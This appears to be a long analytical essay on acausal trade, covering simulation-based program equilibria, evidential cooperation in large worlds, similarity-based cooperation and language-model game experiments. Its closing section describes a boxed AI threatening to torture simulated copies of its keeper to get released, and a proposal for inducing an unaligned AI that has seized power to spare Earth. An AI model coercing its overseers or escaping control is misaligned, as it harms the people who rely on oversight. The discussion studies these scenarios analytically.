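A third player causes the same problem. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each call then makes 2 − 2ε further calls on average, or 1.9 when ε is 0.05. The tenth level would have about 600 calls on average, and the number would keep growing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that for ε below 1/2 the probability of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5% here. Raising ε above 1/2 fixes this, but then the program usually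 cooperates without simulating anyone.

Sometimes a single simulation is enough even with three players. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each program can pick one of the others at random, simulate it and copy its move. A defection then spreads through the group and hurts whoever started it.

This fails when a punishment has to target the right player. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or keep 8, while player 1 can fine one of them 3 and give the money to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell from that simulation alone whom to fine, because player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3.

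Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers and looks for the first number below ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list starts 0.61, 0.34, 0.02. The third number is the first below ε, so the program acts as if it were in the third round of an imaginary repeated game. It first simulates all three players on the list that starts at 0.02, where they act immediately. Then it simulates them on the list that starts at 0.34, where they can see one earlier round. Finally it acts, having seen both rounds. Every copy reads the same list, so no branch of the simulation can continue past 0.02.

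Every branch ends, but with three players and 19 earlier rounds (the average number at ε = 0.05), the program would still make about 275 billion calls. Nearly all of these repeat an earlier calculation with the same code and the same numbers. If the program stores each result and reuses it, it needs only 57 simulations.

Every player must also have access to the same random numbers, which grounded FairBot doesn't require. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but their behaviour no longer matches a repeated game. Oesterheld described this need for coordination as a drawback of the new method. It looks like a serious drawback for civilisations that have never been in contact, since they have no obvious source of shared randomness. The digits of π wouldn't work, because a defector could check whether its list started at the agreed digit and defect only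 if it did, having inferred that it was the real player.

### Which outcomes simulation can support

Cooper and colleagues prove that, with shared randomness, their simulation-based programs can hold in equilibrium any payoffs the players can jointly produce, as long as each player gets more than its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when all the others try to hold it down, which is 1 in the forests-and-music game. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem. Program games in general have a similar one, but the older proof used programs as brittle as CliqueBot.

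As Oesterheld said on AXRP, a folk theorem is a mixed blessing because it covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. For example, B could defect 60% of the time while A always cooperates. A would get 1.2 on average and B 4.2, but A would still have no reason to deviate if the alternative was constant punishment, which would give A only 1.

Without shared randomness, each program has a private list of random numbers, which it passes to the players it simulates. Two players may then see different histories. For example, one may see a third player defect and prepare to punish her, while the other sees everyone cooperate.

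Cooper and colleagues illustrate why shared randomness matters with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A single defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, all three get 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector. With shared randomness, if one pirate defects, the other two both see it and both hire lawyers, so cooperation by all three is an equilibrium.

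With private randomness, a pirate can profit by defecting three quarters of the time. She bases the choice on a number so far down her list that a simulation shows her defecting in every round or in none. Each of the other two pirates catches her with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what she really does. With probability 9/16, both hire a lawyer and she gets 9. Otherwise she gets 14 three quarters of the time and 10 the rest, which averages 13. Overall she averages 10.75, more than her honest share. If the others punish her by defecting instead, she still averages 10.66. Cooper and colleagues also show that no other program that learns about its opponents only by running them can support honest sharing among these pirates.

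If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, private randomness is enough to reach any payoffs above minimax that the players can produce by acting independently. The three-player game with the fines meets this condition, so everyone can cooperate there after all. The forests and music game would also meet it if keeping one's resources were always worth 1 and receiving the other side's gift were always worth 3, which would make the temptation payoff 4, as in Oesterheld's 2022 note.

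Sometimes only one side needs to simulate. In a trust game from the same paper, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Money that is sent doubles, and player 2 either keeps all $6 or returns $4. Player 2 can submit a program that always returns $4 and never simulates anyone. Player 1 then runs that program twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times. One run would not be enough, because a program that kept all $6 a quarter of the time would earn player 2 $2.25 on average, more than the $2 from always returning $4. With two runs, it would earn only about $1.69.

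### Recursive joint simulation

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies agents that watch one simulation together instead of each running their own. For example, a device with both agents' code could simulate their interaction and show them the result on a screen before they act.

A single simulation of this sort does not produce cooperation. Agents who have seen the screen know that they are real and that nobody will observe what they do next, so they defect.

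The device therefore has to work inside the simulations too. With probability *p*, say 99%, it simulates the whole situation, including another use of the device, before the agents act. Otherwise it runs no simulation and the agents must act at once. The innermost pair acts without having seen anything. Each pair above it sees what the pair below did and then acts, up to the real pair, whose actions alone determine the payoffs.

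This is a repeated game if you read it from the inside out, with the innermost simulation as the first round and reality as the last. Suppose a player in an ordinary repeated game discounts the future by a factor *p* per round. If the rounds are numbered from 0 and the weights add up to 1, round *k* has weight *p*^*k*(1 − *p*). With the device, if the simulation probability is *p*, the probability that exactly *k* simulations come before the real interaction is also *p*^*k*(1 − *p*). So any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games, and economists' results about repeated games, including the folk theorem, also apply here.

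Both agents can, for instance, play grim trigger. Each agent knows how many levels of simulation are below it, but not whether any are above it. Whatever number it has seen, the probability that it is real is 1 − *p*. If it defects, it gets 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, its defection leaves its real counterpart with 1. The average is 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, which is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation when *p* is at least 1/2. When *p* is 99%, the average is 1.04.

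Occasional random defection doesn't help here, because both agents watch the same simulations and respond to the same defections. The chance of refusal can therefore be as high as 1/2, whereas grounded FairBot needed an ε of at most 1/3.

This cooperation doesn't depend on a controversial decision theory, since even a CDT agent has a causal reason to behave well if it might be in the simulation.

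The agents must be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues consider the worry that a capable agent could always find an experiment that exposes the simulation. The agents also mustn't know of a maximum depth of nested simulations. An agent that had seen the maximum number of simulations would know it was real and would defect. An agent one level down would then have nothing to lose by defecting either, and the same reasoning would lead to defection at every level down to the innermost pair.

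The device also doesn't guarantee a fair deal. One agent could use grim trigger to demand that the other accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect agents to agree to use the device only if doing so makes all of them better off, which would rule out the worst equilibria.

Distant civilisations can't look at the same screen. Cooper and colleagues' programs are roughly a version of the device that each player can run alone, but they need the shared random numbers in place of the shared screen.

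### Stored results in place of inner simulations

The reader who doubted Critch's efficiency claim also suggested that simulations don't need to be nested. When A simulates B and the simulated B starts to simulate A, A could use a stub (a programming term for a stand-in) to supply the result instead of running the nested simulation. The simulation then ends after one level without a coin flip.

It is hard to know what to put in the stub, because A is still deciding and has no decision to store. Suppose A stores "A cooperates", and the simulated B responds by cooperating. A has learned only that B cooperates when B's simulation of A shows cooperation. If A then exploits this by defecting, the stub was false. The real B, running an unstubbed simulation of A, would predict the defection and defect too.

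A could instead run B twice, once with each possible stub, and see whether B's action changes. On AXRP, Oesterheld mentioned a similar substitution as a way to interpret "what would you do if I defected?" when programs can run each other but not read each other.

The double test works well if B just simulates A and copies it. B cooperates with the cooperative stub and defects against the defecting one, so A chooses between payoffs of 3 and 1 and cooperates. But suppose B runs the same test on A. Inside A's simulation, every question B asks about A gets the same stored answer. If the answer is always "A cooperates", A looks like CooperateBot and B defects to get 5. If the answer is always "A defects", B defects as well. A concludes that B defects whatever A does, so A defects, and by the same reasoning so does B. The test fails because the stub's fixed answer prevents B from finding out whether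 A's action depends on B's.

A stored result needs justification from outside the stub. The programs of Cooper and colleagues have it because they store only the outcome of an identical calculation that they have already finished. Grounded FairBot's blind cooperation is also a kind of stub, and it is justified because the real program does cooperate blindly with probability ε. A proof about A's behaviour would also be enough. Without any of these, A would have to guess from what similar agents tend to do, and the simulation would be no more reliable than that guess.

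A comment on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* suggests a variant in which A inserts its own universe into the simulation that the simulated B is running, to guarantee trade in both directions. This would give the simulated B an accurate view of A's history, but not of the decision A is still making. It also wouldn't help the real B, which has to find out about A on its own.

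### How simulation compares with proof

Grounded FairBot must run the opponent's program on an input of its choice, but it doesn't need to read the program. FairBot must read the code and derive a theorem from it. Cooper and colleagues argue that this may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network, whereas running the network is routine. Their own programs for several players need more access than grounded FairBot does, because they also control the random numbers that a simulated opponent receives and must detect whether it uses any others.

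Simulation is also easier to program than proof. The blog post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives a version of grounded FairBot in a few lines of Python. Its author thought proving things about arbitrary programs was beyond their skill, but complained that the simulations could take a long time.

Filan found the long chains wasteful too. The proof that two FairBots cooperate has a fixed length, while two grounded FairBots with a small ε pass the same answer back and forth many times. Oesterheld largely agreed, and suggested running the opponent through a compiler that looks for shortcuts before executing the program. The compiler could detect that the opponent is another grounded FairBot and that every call just passes "cooperate" along, then return that answer immediately. Filan pointed out that this amounts to checking for some proofs. Oesterheld agreed, though only for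 a few specific kinds of proof, so simulating this efficiently already involves a little abstract modelling.

How much the waste matters depends on how much computation one call takes. Twenty runs of a short program take almost no time, while a blind search for a proof could take longer than the universe will last. Twenty runs of a civilisation's decision-making might use resources worth more than the forests and the music.

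Players don't have to agree on a method in advance. Oesterheld proves in a 2022 note that grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other.

1. ⊢ □G → F. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does.
2. ⊢ F → G. Grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so if FairBot cooperates, it does too.
3. ⊢ □G → G. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ G. This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

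FairBot finds the proof of G and cooperates, and grounded FairBot copies its move. The argument is even simpler for CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Line 2, with CIMCIC in place of FairBot, is the proof it searches for, so it doesn't need Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but grounded FairBot is designed to cooperate occasionally, even with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore adjusts PrudentBot to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.95 when ε is 0.05. With a higher θ, PrudentBot defects, and grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

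The note mostly sets aside limits on proof length, and it doesn't count the computation needed to run the opponent. When grounded FairBot simulates a FairBot with a limit on proof length, the simulations don't form a long chain, because FairBot doesn't simulate anyone. But the simulation has to run FairBot's entire proof search, so against this opponent grounded FairBot has to do that computation too.

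## The case that a rough picture of other agents is enough

FairBot and grounded FairBot both need the opponent's program, and distant civilisations can't get each other's. Under Hofstadter's superrationality, a player needs to know only that the other players will reason about the problem in the same way. A and B evolved separately and want different things, so A can't count on B to reason as it does.

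ECL avoids the difficulty because A reasons about civilisations in general rather than B in particular. In a large enough universe, some civilisations will reason as A does, and A doesn't need to know which.

### From one partner to a population

Oesterheld proposed ECL in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide cooperation via superrationality", and Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, built a mathematical model of it. The argument is that the universe is so large that it probably contains a vast number of civilisations that can never affect each other. Some are so similar to humans that a human decision is evidence about theirs. They don't all have the same goals, and pursuing one goal in one place tends to have diminishing returns, so everyone could gain if each civilisation served a mixture of goals. Nobody can enforce that arrangement, but a civilisation's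 decision to adopt or refuse it is evidence that similar civilisations are making the same decision.

Oesterheld concluded that such agents should act on a compromise among all their values. This could change their priorities a good deal. For example, campaigning for one's own values would be evidence that agents with other values are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts might cancel out.

### Types, beliefs and dependence

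Each player in Treutlein's model is a whole civilisation, cut off from the others. Its type consists of its values and its abilities. A civilisation knows its own type, but all it knows about the others is how many there are and how probable each type is. Treutlein writes p(t′ | t) for the probability a civilisation of type t assigns to any given other civilisation having type t′.

The model assumes that values add up across civilisations. This suits someone who cares about the total amount of forest in the universe, but not someone who cares about the average per planet. Let n be the number of civilisations, and let u(t′→t) be what one civilisation of type t′ achieves for the values of type t. A civilisation of type t then expects

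u(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′→t),

where the sum covers every type, including t. The first term is what the civilisation does for its own values at home. With a large n, this is negligible compared with what everyone else does.

A compromise therefore benefits type t if the expected gain from other types' cooperation is larger than the expected loss from its own type's cooperation. If A makes music for strangers, that is evidence that other forest-loving civilisations are doing the same and so planting fewer forests, which is a loss by A's values.

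Treutlein represents the dependence between choices with a joint probability distribution over all the civilisations' actions. A civilisation works out the expected payoff of each action by conditioning on having taken it, as EDT recommends. A dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, is a shared distribution in which every action an agent might take has the highest expected payoff available to that agent. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if both players are confident that their choices match, because cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3 and defecting 1.

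The concept of dependency equilibrium rules out very few outcomes. Treutlein proves that any outcome everyone prefers to an ordinary equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium, including the lopsided deal in which A always cooperates and B defects 60% of the time. The concept also requires all players to hold the same beliefs about how their actions depend on each other. Treutlein considers this too restrictive unless something forces the beliefs to agree, as repeated interaction or mutual simulation might.

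### A case with two types

Suppose there are 1,001 civilisations, including A, and each wants either forests or music. A civilisation that keeps its resources produces 1 unit of value for its own type, and one that gives them away produces 3 for the other type. A thinks the two types are equally common, so it expects 500 other forest-lovers and 500 music-lovers. Forest-lovers would get 501 units in total if everyone keeps their resources and 1,500 if everyone gives them away.

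A controls only its own choice, so it has to consider how much evidence that choice gives about the others' choices. Suppose every other civilisation is 10 percentage points more likely to give if A gives than if A keeps. If A gives, the music-lovers then contribute an extra 500 × 0.1 × 3 = 150 on average, the other forest-lovers contribute 500 × 0.1 × 1 = 50 less, and A contributes 1 less. Giving is therefore better by 99.

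A much weaker correlation would be enough, because a large population makes up for weak evidence about each member. If the shift is *d* for both types, giving is worthwhile when 1,500*d* − 500*d* is at least 1, so *d* has to be at least 0.001, a tenth of a percentage point. If B were the only other civilisation, A would need 3*d* to be at least 1, a shift of about 33 percentage points.

It doesn't make up for evidence that is mostly about A's own type. Other forest-lovers share A's goal, and perhaps the history and temperament behind it, so A's choice may reveal more about them than about music-lovers. Suppose A's choice shifts the forest-lovers by 10 points and the music-lovers by 2. By giving, A would gain 30 from the music-lovers and lose 51, so it should keep its resources. Giving is worthwhile only if the music-lovers' shift is at least 3.4 points. With more civilisations, this threshold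 falls towards a third of the forest-lovers' shift, but never below it.

A's beliefs about the proportions also matter. If A thinks that only a quarter of the others are music-lovers, even a perfect correlation isn't quite enough, because 250 gifts worth 3 each only cancel out the losses from 750 forest-lovers.

The result changes if returns diminish, because each side can then give a little and lose little. The next table assumes two types with equal resources and perfectly correlated choices. Each type gives the share of its resources that is best for both. In one version, spending a share *x* of a civilisation's resources on a goal is worth √*x*. In the other, it is worth ln(1 + 1,000*x*), which rises steeply at first and then flattens. The gain is relative to no trade.

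| Believed share of the other type | Given away (square root) | Gain (square root) | Given away (logarithm) | Gain (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41.4% | 50% | 80.0% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 5.9% |

Treutlein found that with square-root returns, the gains fall roughly with the square of the proportion a civilisation assigns to the other type, a pattern Stuart Armstrong had called a "double decrease". A civilisation that thinks the other type is rarer gives it less and expects fewer gifts in return. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly. Whether a rough estimate of the proportions is good enough therefore depends on the returns. Mistaking a quarter for a tenth matters a great deal in either case, but with logarithmic returns the gains at a tenth are still worthwhile.

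### Agreeing on a compromise without contact

In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Every unit that either spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Bob gets √(2*y) from each person who spends *y* units on his goal. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If each spends 2 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4.

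Alice and Bob could each spend any equal amount between 1.25 and 2.5 units on Bob's goal, and neither would be worse off than without the deal. Alice prefers the low end. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains and here gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob 3.8. It follows from plausible axioms, so agents who have never met might all settle on it. Oesterheld had suggested rescaling everyone's utility function to a common range and maximising the sum. Treutlein objects that this could leave some agents worse off than if they had refused to take part.

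Alice and Bob would lose little from a misunderstanding. Suppose each acts on the deal that suits them best, so that Alice spends 1.25 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends 2.5 on it. Alice still gets 11.25 and Bob 3.82, nearly as much as under the Nash solution. This gives some support to the view that a rough picture is enough, although Alice and Bob do know each other's goals and resources. With more players, a subgroup may do better by leaving the general compromise and making its own, and Treutlein shows that the Nash solution doesn't always prevent this.

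### What A still has to estimate

A has to estimate the distribution of values from a single observed civilisation and some general theory. A commenter on Critch's post suggested that powerful beings probably value survival and resources, since they would otherwise not have become powerful. The commenter also guessed that most minds learn by reward and punishment, which would make happiness and suffering common concerns. Such arguments may identify a few widespread values, but they are much less useful for estimating how common each one is, which is the number in the table's first column.

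A also needs to know how many civilisations reason in this way. Treutlein treats those that don't as additional types. If only a tenth of each type responds to such reasoning, the gains and losses both shrink to a tenth, and in a large universe the decision hardly changes. There is little evidence about the fraction itself. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that more capable language models have attitudes more favourable to EDT. These models all learned from human writing, so the finding is weak evidence that capable reasoners everywhere converge on EDT.

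The strength of the correlation is the hardest to estimate, and Treutlein leaves open how to measure it. To find out what its choice implies, A has to ask what a similar but not identical mind would do in a similar but not identical situation, while that mind asks the same about A. A can't establish the correlation before choosing, because how A chooses is part of what the other mind is trying to work out. Treutlein therefore sees no principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade by mutual simulation. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, connected this problem with his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

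So A faces a milder form of the circularity that simulators and provers face. A can respond by choosing a policy so simple that similar minds would probably choose it too, but it can't calculate how probable that is. Another commenter on Critch's post argued that ECL works only among agents whose decisions already depend on each other, and that these may be few. The commenter considered simulation useful because it creates dependence where there was none. If B simulates A and copies what it sees, A's choice affects B's, however little their minds have in common.

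### Critch's acausal economy

Critch goes further and thinks that A shouldn't look for a particular B with a taste for music, because that is an inefficient way to trade. A should instead work out what the whole "acausal economy" values and produce that, so that many civilisations reward it at once. Suppose A can make either something worth 3 to one civilisation in a hundred or something worth 0.5 to all of them. The first is worth an average of 0.03 per civilisation and the second 0.5. The second also requires less knowledge, because A doesn't have to estimate how common a rare taste is.

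Critch thinks that civilisations would settle on norms as well as exchange favours. Each has some influence over what the others collectively value or tolerate, and can refuse certain kinds of trade, as in an embargo. To find the norms, a civilisation reflects on whether beings who reflected on a norm would support it, and supports it if they would. Critch thinks this circular-sounding reasoning can end without a regress, as the proof of Payor's lemma does.

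Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. "Get my consent before entering my home" is a norm about a boundary, unlike "copy this season's fashions". Boundaries are easy to notice, so a civilisation that reflects on such a norm can expect many others to have reflected on it too. On a cosmic scale, the norm would require aliens to get some form of consent before they visit. Critch doesn't argue for this conclusion in detail, and he says the norms are not so compelling that everyone follows them automatically.

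The commenter who compared distant civilisations to human societies gave a reason to expect such shortcuts to work. The full set of possible deals may have recurring patterns at a small scale and stable dynamics at a large one, which a civilisation could learn without modelling anyone in detail. It might run one coarse simulation of everything instead of a precise one of each partner. How much of the information this would recover depends on how regular the patterns are, which nobody has measured.

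Wei Dai, replying to Critch, doubted that norms would be the outcome. Each civilisation might instead work out its ultimate values, write them down as a utility function and merge it with everyone else's. He also pointed out that if civilisations often lose control of the AI systems they build, much of the acausal economy may consist of those systems, which would make its values even harder to guess. Critch replied that merging is risky. The parties would have to decide how to combine their functions, for example by adding or multiplying them, and one party might have exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. They would need norms about when and how to merge before they could start.

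Treutlein's results support Wei Dai in one respect: cooperators capture all the possible gains only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, which is close to the merger Wei Dai describes. A norm of asking for consent misses many of those gains, but it is much better suited to agents that know little about each other, because it requires no weights and no survey of their values. Critch's reply shows that a merger needs some preliminary rules, but not that those rules would be about boundaries or that civilisations would stop at them without going on to merge.

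### Cooperation from a single number

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) reduces an agent's picture of its opponent to one number. In its model, two players each submit a policy to act for them. Each policy receives a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ and then chooses an action.

Suppose keeping is worth 1 and receiving a gift is worth 3, as in the two-type case. Players A and B each pick a threshold, and each player's policy cooperates if the measured difference is at or below that player's threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus uniform random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and each player gets 3. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. A's policy then cooperates 80% of the time and B's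 90%, so A gets 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9. A loses by being slightly less cooperative because the gap makes B's policy cooperate less often.

With a suitable measure of how different two players are, showing them that one number can support every outcome that full access to each other's code can support. The range of outcomes is much narrower if the measure is symmetric, copies get the lowest readings, and players can learn little about a policy from a high reading. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that under these conditions, in symmetric games where each player's action contributes separately to the payoffs, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. This avoids the unequal deals that both the folk theorems and dependency equilibria allow.

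They also tested whether neural networks could learn such policies in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. In all 26 runs where the networks only learned to respond to each other, they generally ended up defecting. In 28 other runs, each network first practised cooperating with copies of itself and defecting against random opponents. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.77.

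In this model, changing a policy changes the number that the opponent sees, so even a CDT player has a reason to submit a cooperative policy. But when A or B changes its mind, nothing that the other can observe changes.

Kundu and colleagues studied agents that receive a similarity score and have to decide what it means. In their equilibrium concept, *b* is the probability that the other agent would make the same switch if A switched to a different action. Otherwise, the other agent would not change its action. With the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation gets *b* + 5(1 − *b*) on average, which is no more than 3 once *b* is at least 1/2. The threshold is different if the score is read as the probability that the other agent matches A's action. It is 5/7 if a non-matching agent does the opposite of A, as in the first calculation for EDT, and 1/3 if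 a non-matching agent always defects. A score of 60% would justify cooperation when the threshold is 1/2 or 1/3, but not when it is 5/7, so A needs to know what dissimilar agents do as well as how similar they are.

Kundu and colleagues gave such scores to nine language models playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often on the grounds that it couldn't affect the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%.

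Five of the models also received scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated these as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A similarity score helps only if it concerns how the agents make this particular decision, which the other three models didn't take into account. A civilisation that infers its similarity to others from general features, such as having evolved or having science, could make the same mistake.

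### Partial transparency

In the experiments of Duclaux and colleagues on partial transparency, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. The distribution depends on the opponent's actual program but may not identify it. Transparency is 0 if the distribution reveals nothing about the opponent's identity and 1 if it removes all uncertainty. A program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α, its level of caution, to opponents with which it would cooperate under full transparency.

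With eight possible programs, cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. At α = 0.8, when programs receive a signal about their opponents' behaviour, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 there is a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. For less cautious programs, with α = 0.5, cooperation starts at 0.14 if the signal is about the opponent's behaviour and at 0.07 if it is about the text of the opponent's code.

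These surprisingly low figures support the view that a rough picture can be enough, but they depend on the setup. The programs have a list of eight possible opponents, whereas A doesn't have a list of possible civilisations. The outcomes of some pairings depend on the open problem about proof length, so Duclaux and colleagues had to assume an answer. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

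They also prove a limit on what partial information can do. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Then pure program equilibria can support only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. So even detailed information about an opponent doesn't make cooperation possible if that information would be the same when the opponent defects.

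A's picture of distant civilisations is of this kind, because A infers it from general facts about evolution, intelligence and values, and it would be the same whether or not B planted the forests. Such a picture can't support cooperation if A and B choose policies as players in an ordinary game do, each considering what it could gain by changing its own policy while the other's stays fixed. Superrationality and ECL avoid this result by treating A's change of policy as evidence that similar agents are changing theirs. A rough picture is therefore enough only for agents that accept this kind of reasoning.

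## The case for simulating whole civilisations

Even without B's program, A could simulate a young planet, let life and politics develop there, and watch what the inhabitants do once they become powerful. By repeating this with many planets, A would learn how often civilisations like B plant forests for strangers, and what they do when the strangers give nothing back. A couldn't learn this from general facts about evolution and intelligence. The method needs enormous computing power, and A sees a sample of possible Bs instead of the real one.

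### What a trader would simulate

Tom Davidson argues in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (2026) that our world is what a trader would want to simulate, because it is about to gain the ability to lock in deals. A simulation of this period shows who holds power after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), what they value and whether they want to trade acausally. A simulation that stopped much earlier would show none of this, and one that started much later would take far more resources because it would have to include a far more powerful civilisation.

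A sceptic in Davidson's post suggests that someone might simulate Earth for entertainment or to study alternative histories. Davidson replies that these simulations contain the same information as the ones traders would run, so their owners could sell it to traders. This would be an ordinary sale, since buyer and seller live in the same universe, and traders who bought the information would need to run fewer simulations of their own.

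This weakens Critch's efficiency argument, because a trader who buys the record of a finished simulation pays only the asking price, as someone else has already done the computing. Scientists might be among the sellers. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) suggests that any civilisation puzzled by the absence of aliens could simulate many possible civilisations to estimate how they are distributed. A has to guess the same distribution when it estimates how common music-lovers are.

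Commenters doubted that the records would be so useful. An entertainer might run an event ten times and keep the most exciting version. If a dramatic ending has a 10% chance in each run, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten runs has one, so a buyer who assumed the records were typical would think such endings over six times as common as they are. The buyer could correct for this by also buying the discarded runs. Another commenter observed that people produce information useful to others far more often than they sell it. That is a fair reply to Davidson's claim that owners would "obviously" sell, but he only needs some of them to sell.

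### Simulating the founders, proving things about the successor

A trader can also simulate a civilisation's early history and then try to prove what it will do later. Suppose B's people plan to give an AI system permanent control of their planets. After the handover, B may have as much computing power as A, in which case A can't simulate all of B on a fraction of its own hardware. But A can simulate B's people up to the day they finish the system, pause the simulation and read the system's code. A can then look for a proof that the system plants forests if and only if the system can establish that A makes music.

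Critch's theorems need the other agent's code, which the simulation produces here. A can then use a proof instead of running a huge agent that might be simulating A in return. Simulating the early history causes no regress, because B's people can't simulate anyone yet. They might even help by designing their AI successor to be easy for agents like DupocBot to verify, whereas an evolved civilisation has no designers who could do this.

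If B's universe were deterministic and A knew its laws and starting state, a single run would produce the real successor's code. Otherwise each run produces a different successor, and A learns only how often successors are conditional cooperators. In the original forests-and-music game, A gains by cooperating only if more than a third of them are, assuming the rest defect. Some successors may also be large neural networks, and A might be unable to prove whether those are conditional cooperators.

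### Counterparts with a shared origin

A civilisation knows most about counterparts that share its origin. Suppose factions on Earth can't agree on what to do with space, so they divide it up, and each sends probes carrying its own values to a different region. The expansion of the universe eventually puts the regions out of contact. The probe from a faction that values forests finds plenty of material for computers but few good planets, while the probe from a faction that values music finds the reverse. Each probe has records of the other's design, goals and history, and may have seen the other's destination as it was long ago. Each can use this information to simulate the other's decision, and do what the other wants if the simulation shows that the other will do the same. With an alien counterpart, a probe would have to guess all this information, perhaps including the laws of physics.

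On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches that can't affect each other. Two branches that split recently would be similar because they share a past up to the split, so a simulator only needs to work out what happened afterwards.

### Simulation as an incentive

A simulation can also change what an agent does, if the agent can't tell whether it is inside one. In *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander describes such a threat, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. An AI locked in a box tells its keeper that it has created a million conscious copies of him, all hearing the same message, and will torture them unless he lets it out. If the keeper believes this, he must conclude that he is almost certainly a copy.

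A reward can work in the same way. Let *s* be an agent's credence that it is in a simulation, *c* the cost of a concession if the agent is in the real world, and *R* the reward that a simulator pays for conceding. Assume that conceding costs nothing inside the simulation. A CDT agent then expects to gain *sR* and lose (1 − *s*)*c*, so it should concede if

*s* > *c* / (*c* + *R*).

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes such a reward. If humans one day have a superintelligence that shares their aims, they could simulate many societies on the verge of AGI and watch what each AI does after taking over. An AI that commits itself to leaving the humans on Earth alone gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that doesn't can expect at best a server to run on. An AI that really has taken over might suspect that it is in one of these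 tests. If sparing Earth means giving up one planet when its world is real and gaining ten when it is in a test, it should spare Earth if *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%. It expects to gain 4.5 planets if *s* is 50% and to lose 0.45 if *s* is 5%. It has to commit itself before it becomes capable enough to find out whether its world is real.

One way to set *s* is to count copies. In an example from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Theodora wakes twice and runs three simulations of Dorothea each time. There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is in a simulation is 6/7, and she would accept a real loss of up to six times the reward. When CDT agents count themselves this way, the policies open to them include the one they would have chosen in advance. The method gets less clear if a predictor can run an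 agent's code once and read off the probability of each action, because the number of runs is then a poor measure of the strength of the prediction. If the predictor uses only a proof, the agent can't be a copy, so a CDT agent has no incentive to accept such a loss.

Running more simulations doesn't reduce the total reward a simulator must give to win concessions, because each extra copy makes an AI more confident that it is simulated but must also be rewarded. Suppose a fraction *w* of civilisations keep control of their AIs and run *N* simulations each, while the rest lose control. The odds that an AI is in a simulation are then *wN* to 1 − *w*. If *R* is the reward to each simulated AI that concedes and *c* is what a real AI gives up by conceding, an AI should concede if *wNR* > (1 − *w*)*c*. The simulators must therefore give more in total than the real AIs give up. If 1% of civilisations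 keep control and a concession is one planet, each simulator must give more than 99 planets, whether as ten planets to each of ten copies or as one planet to each of a hundred.

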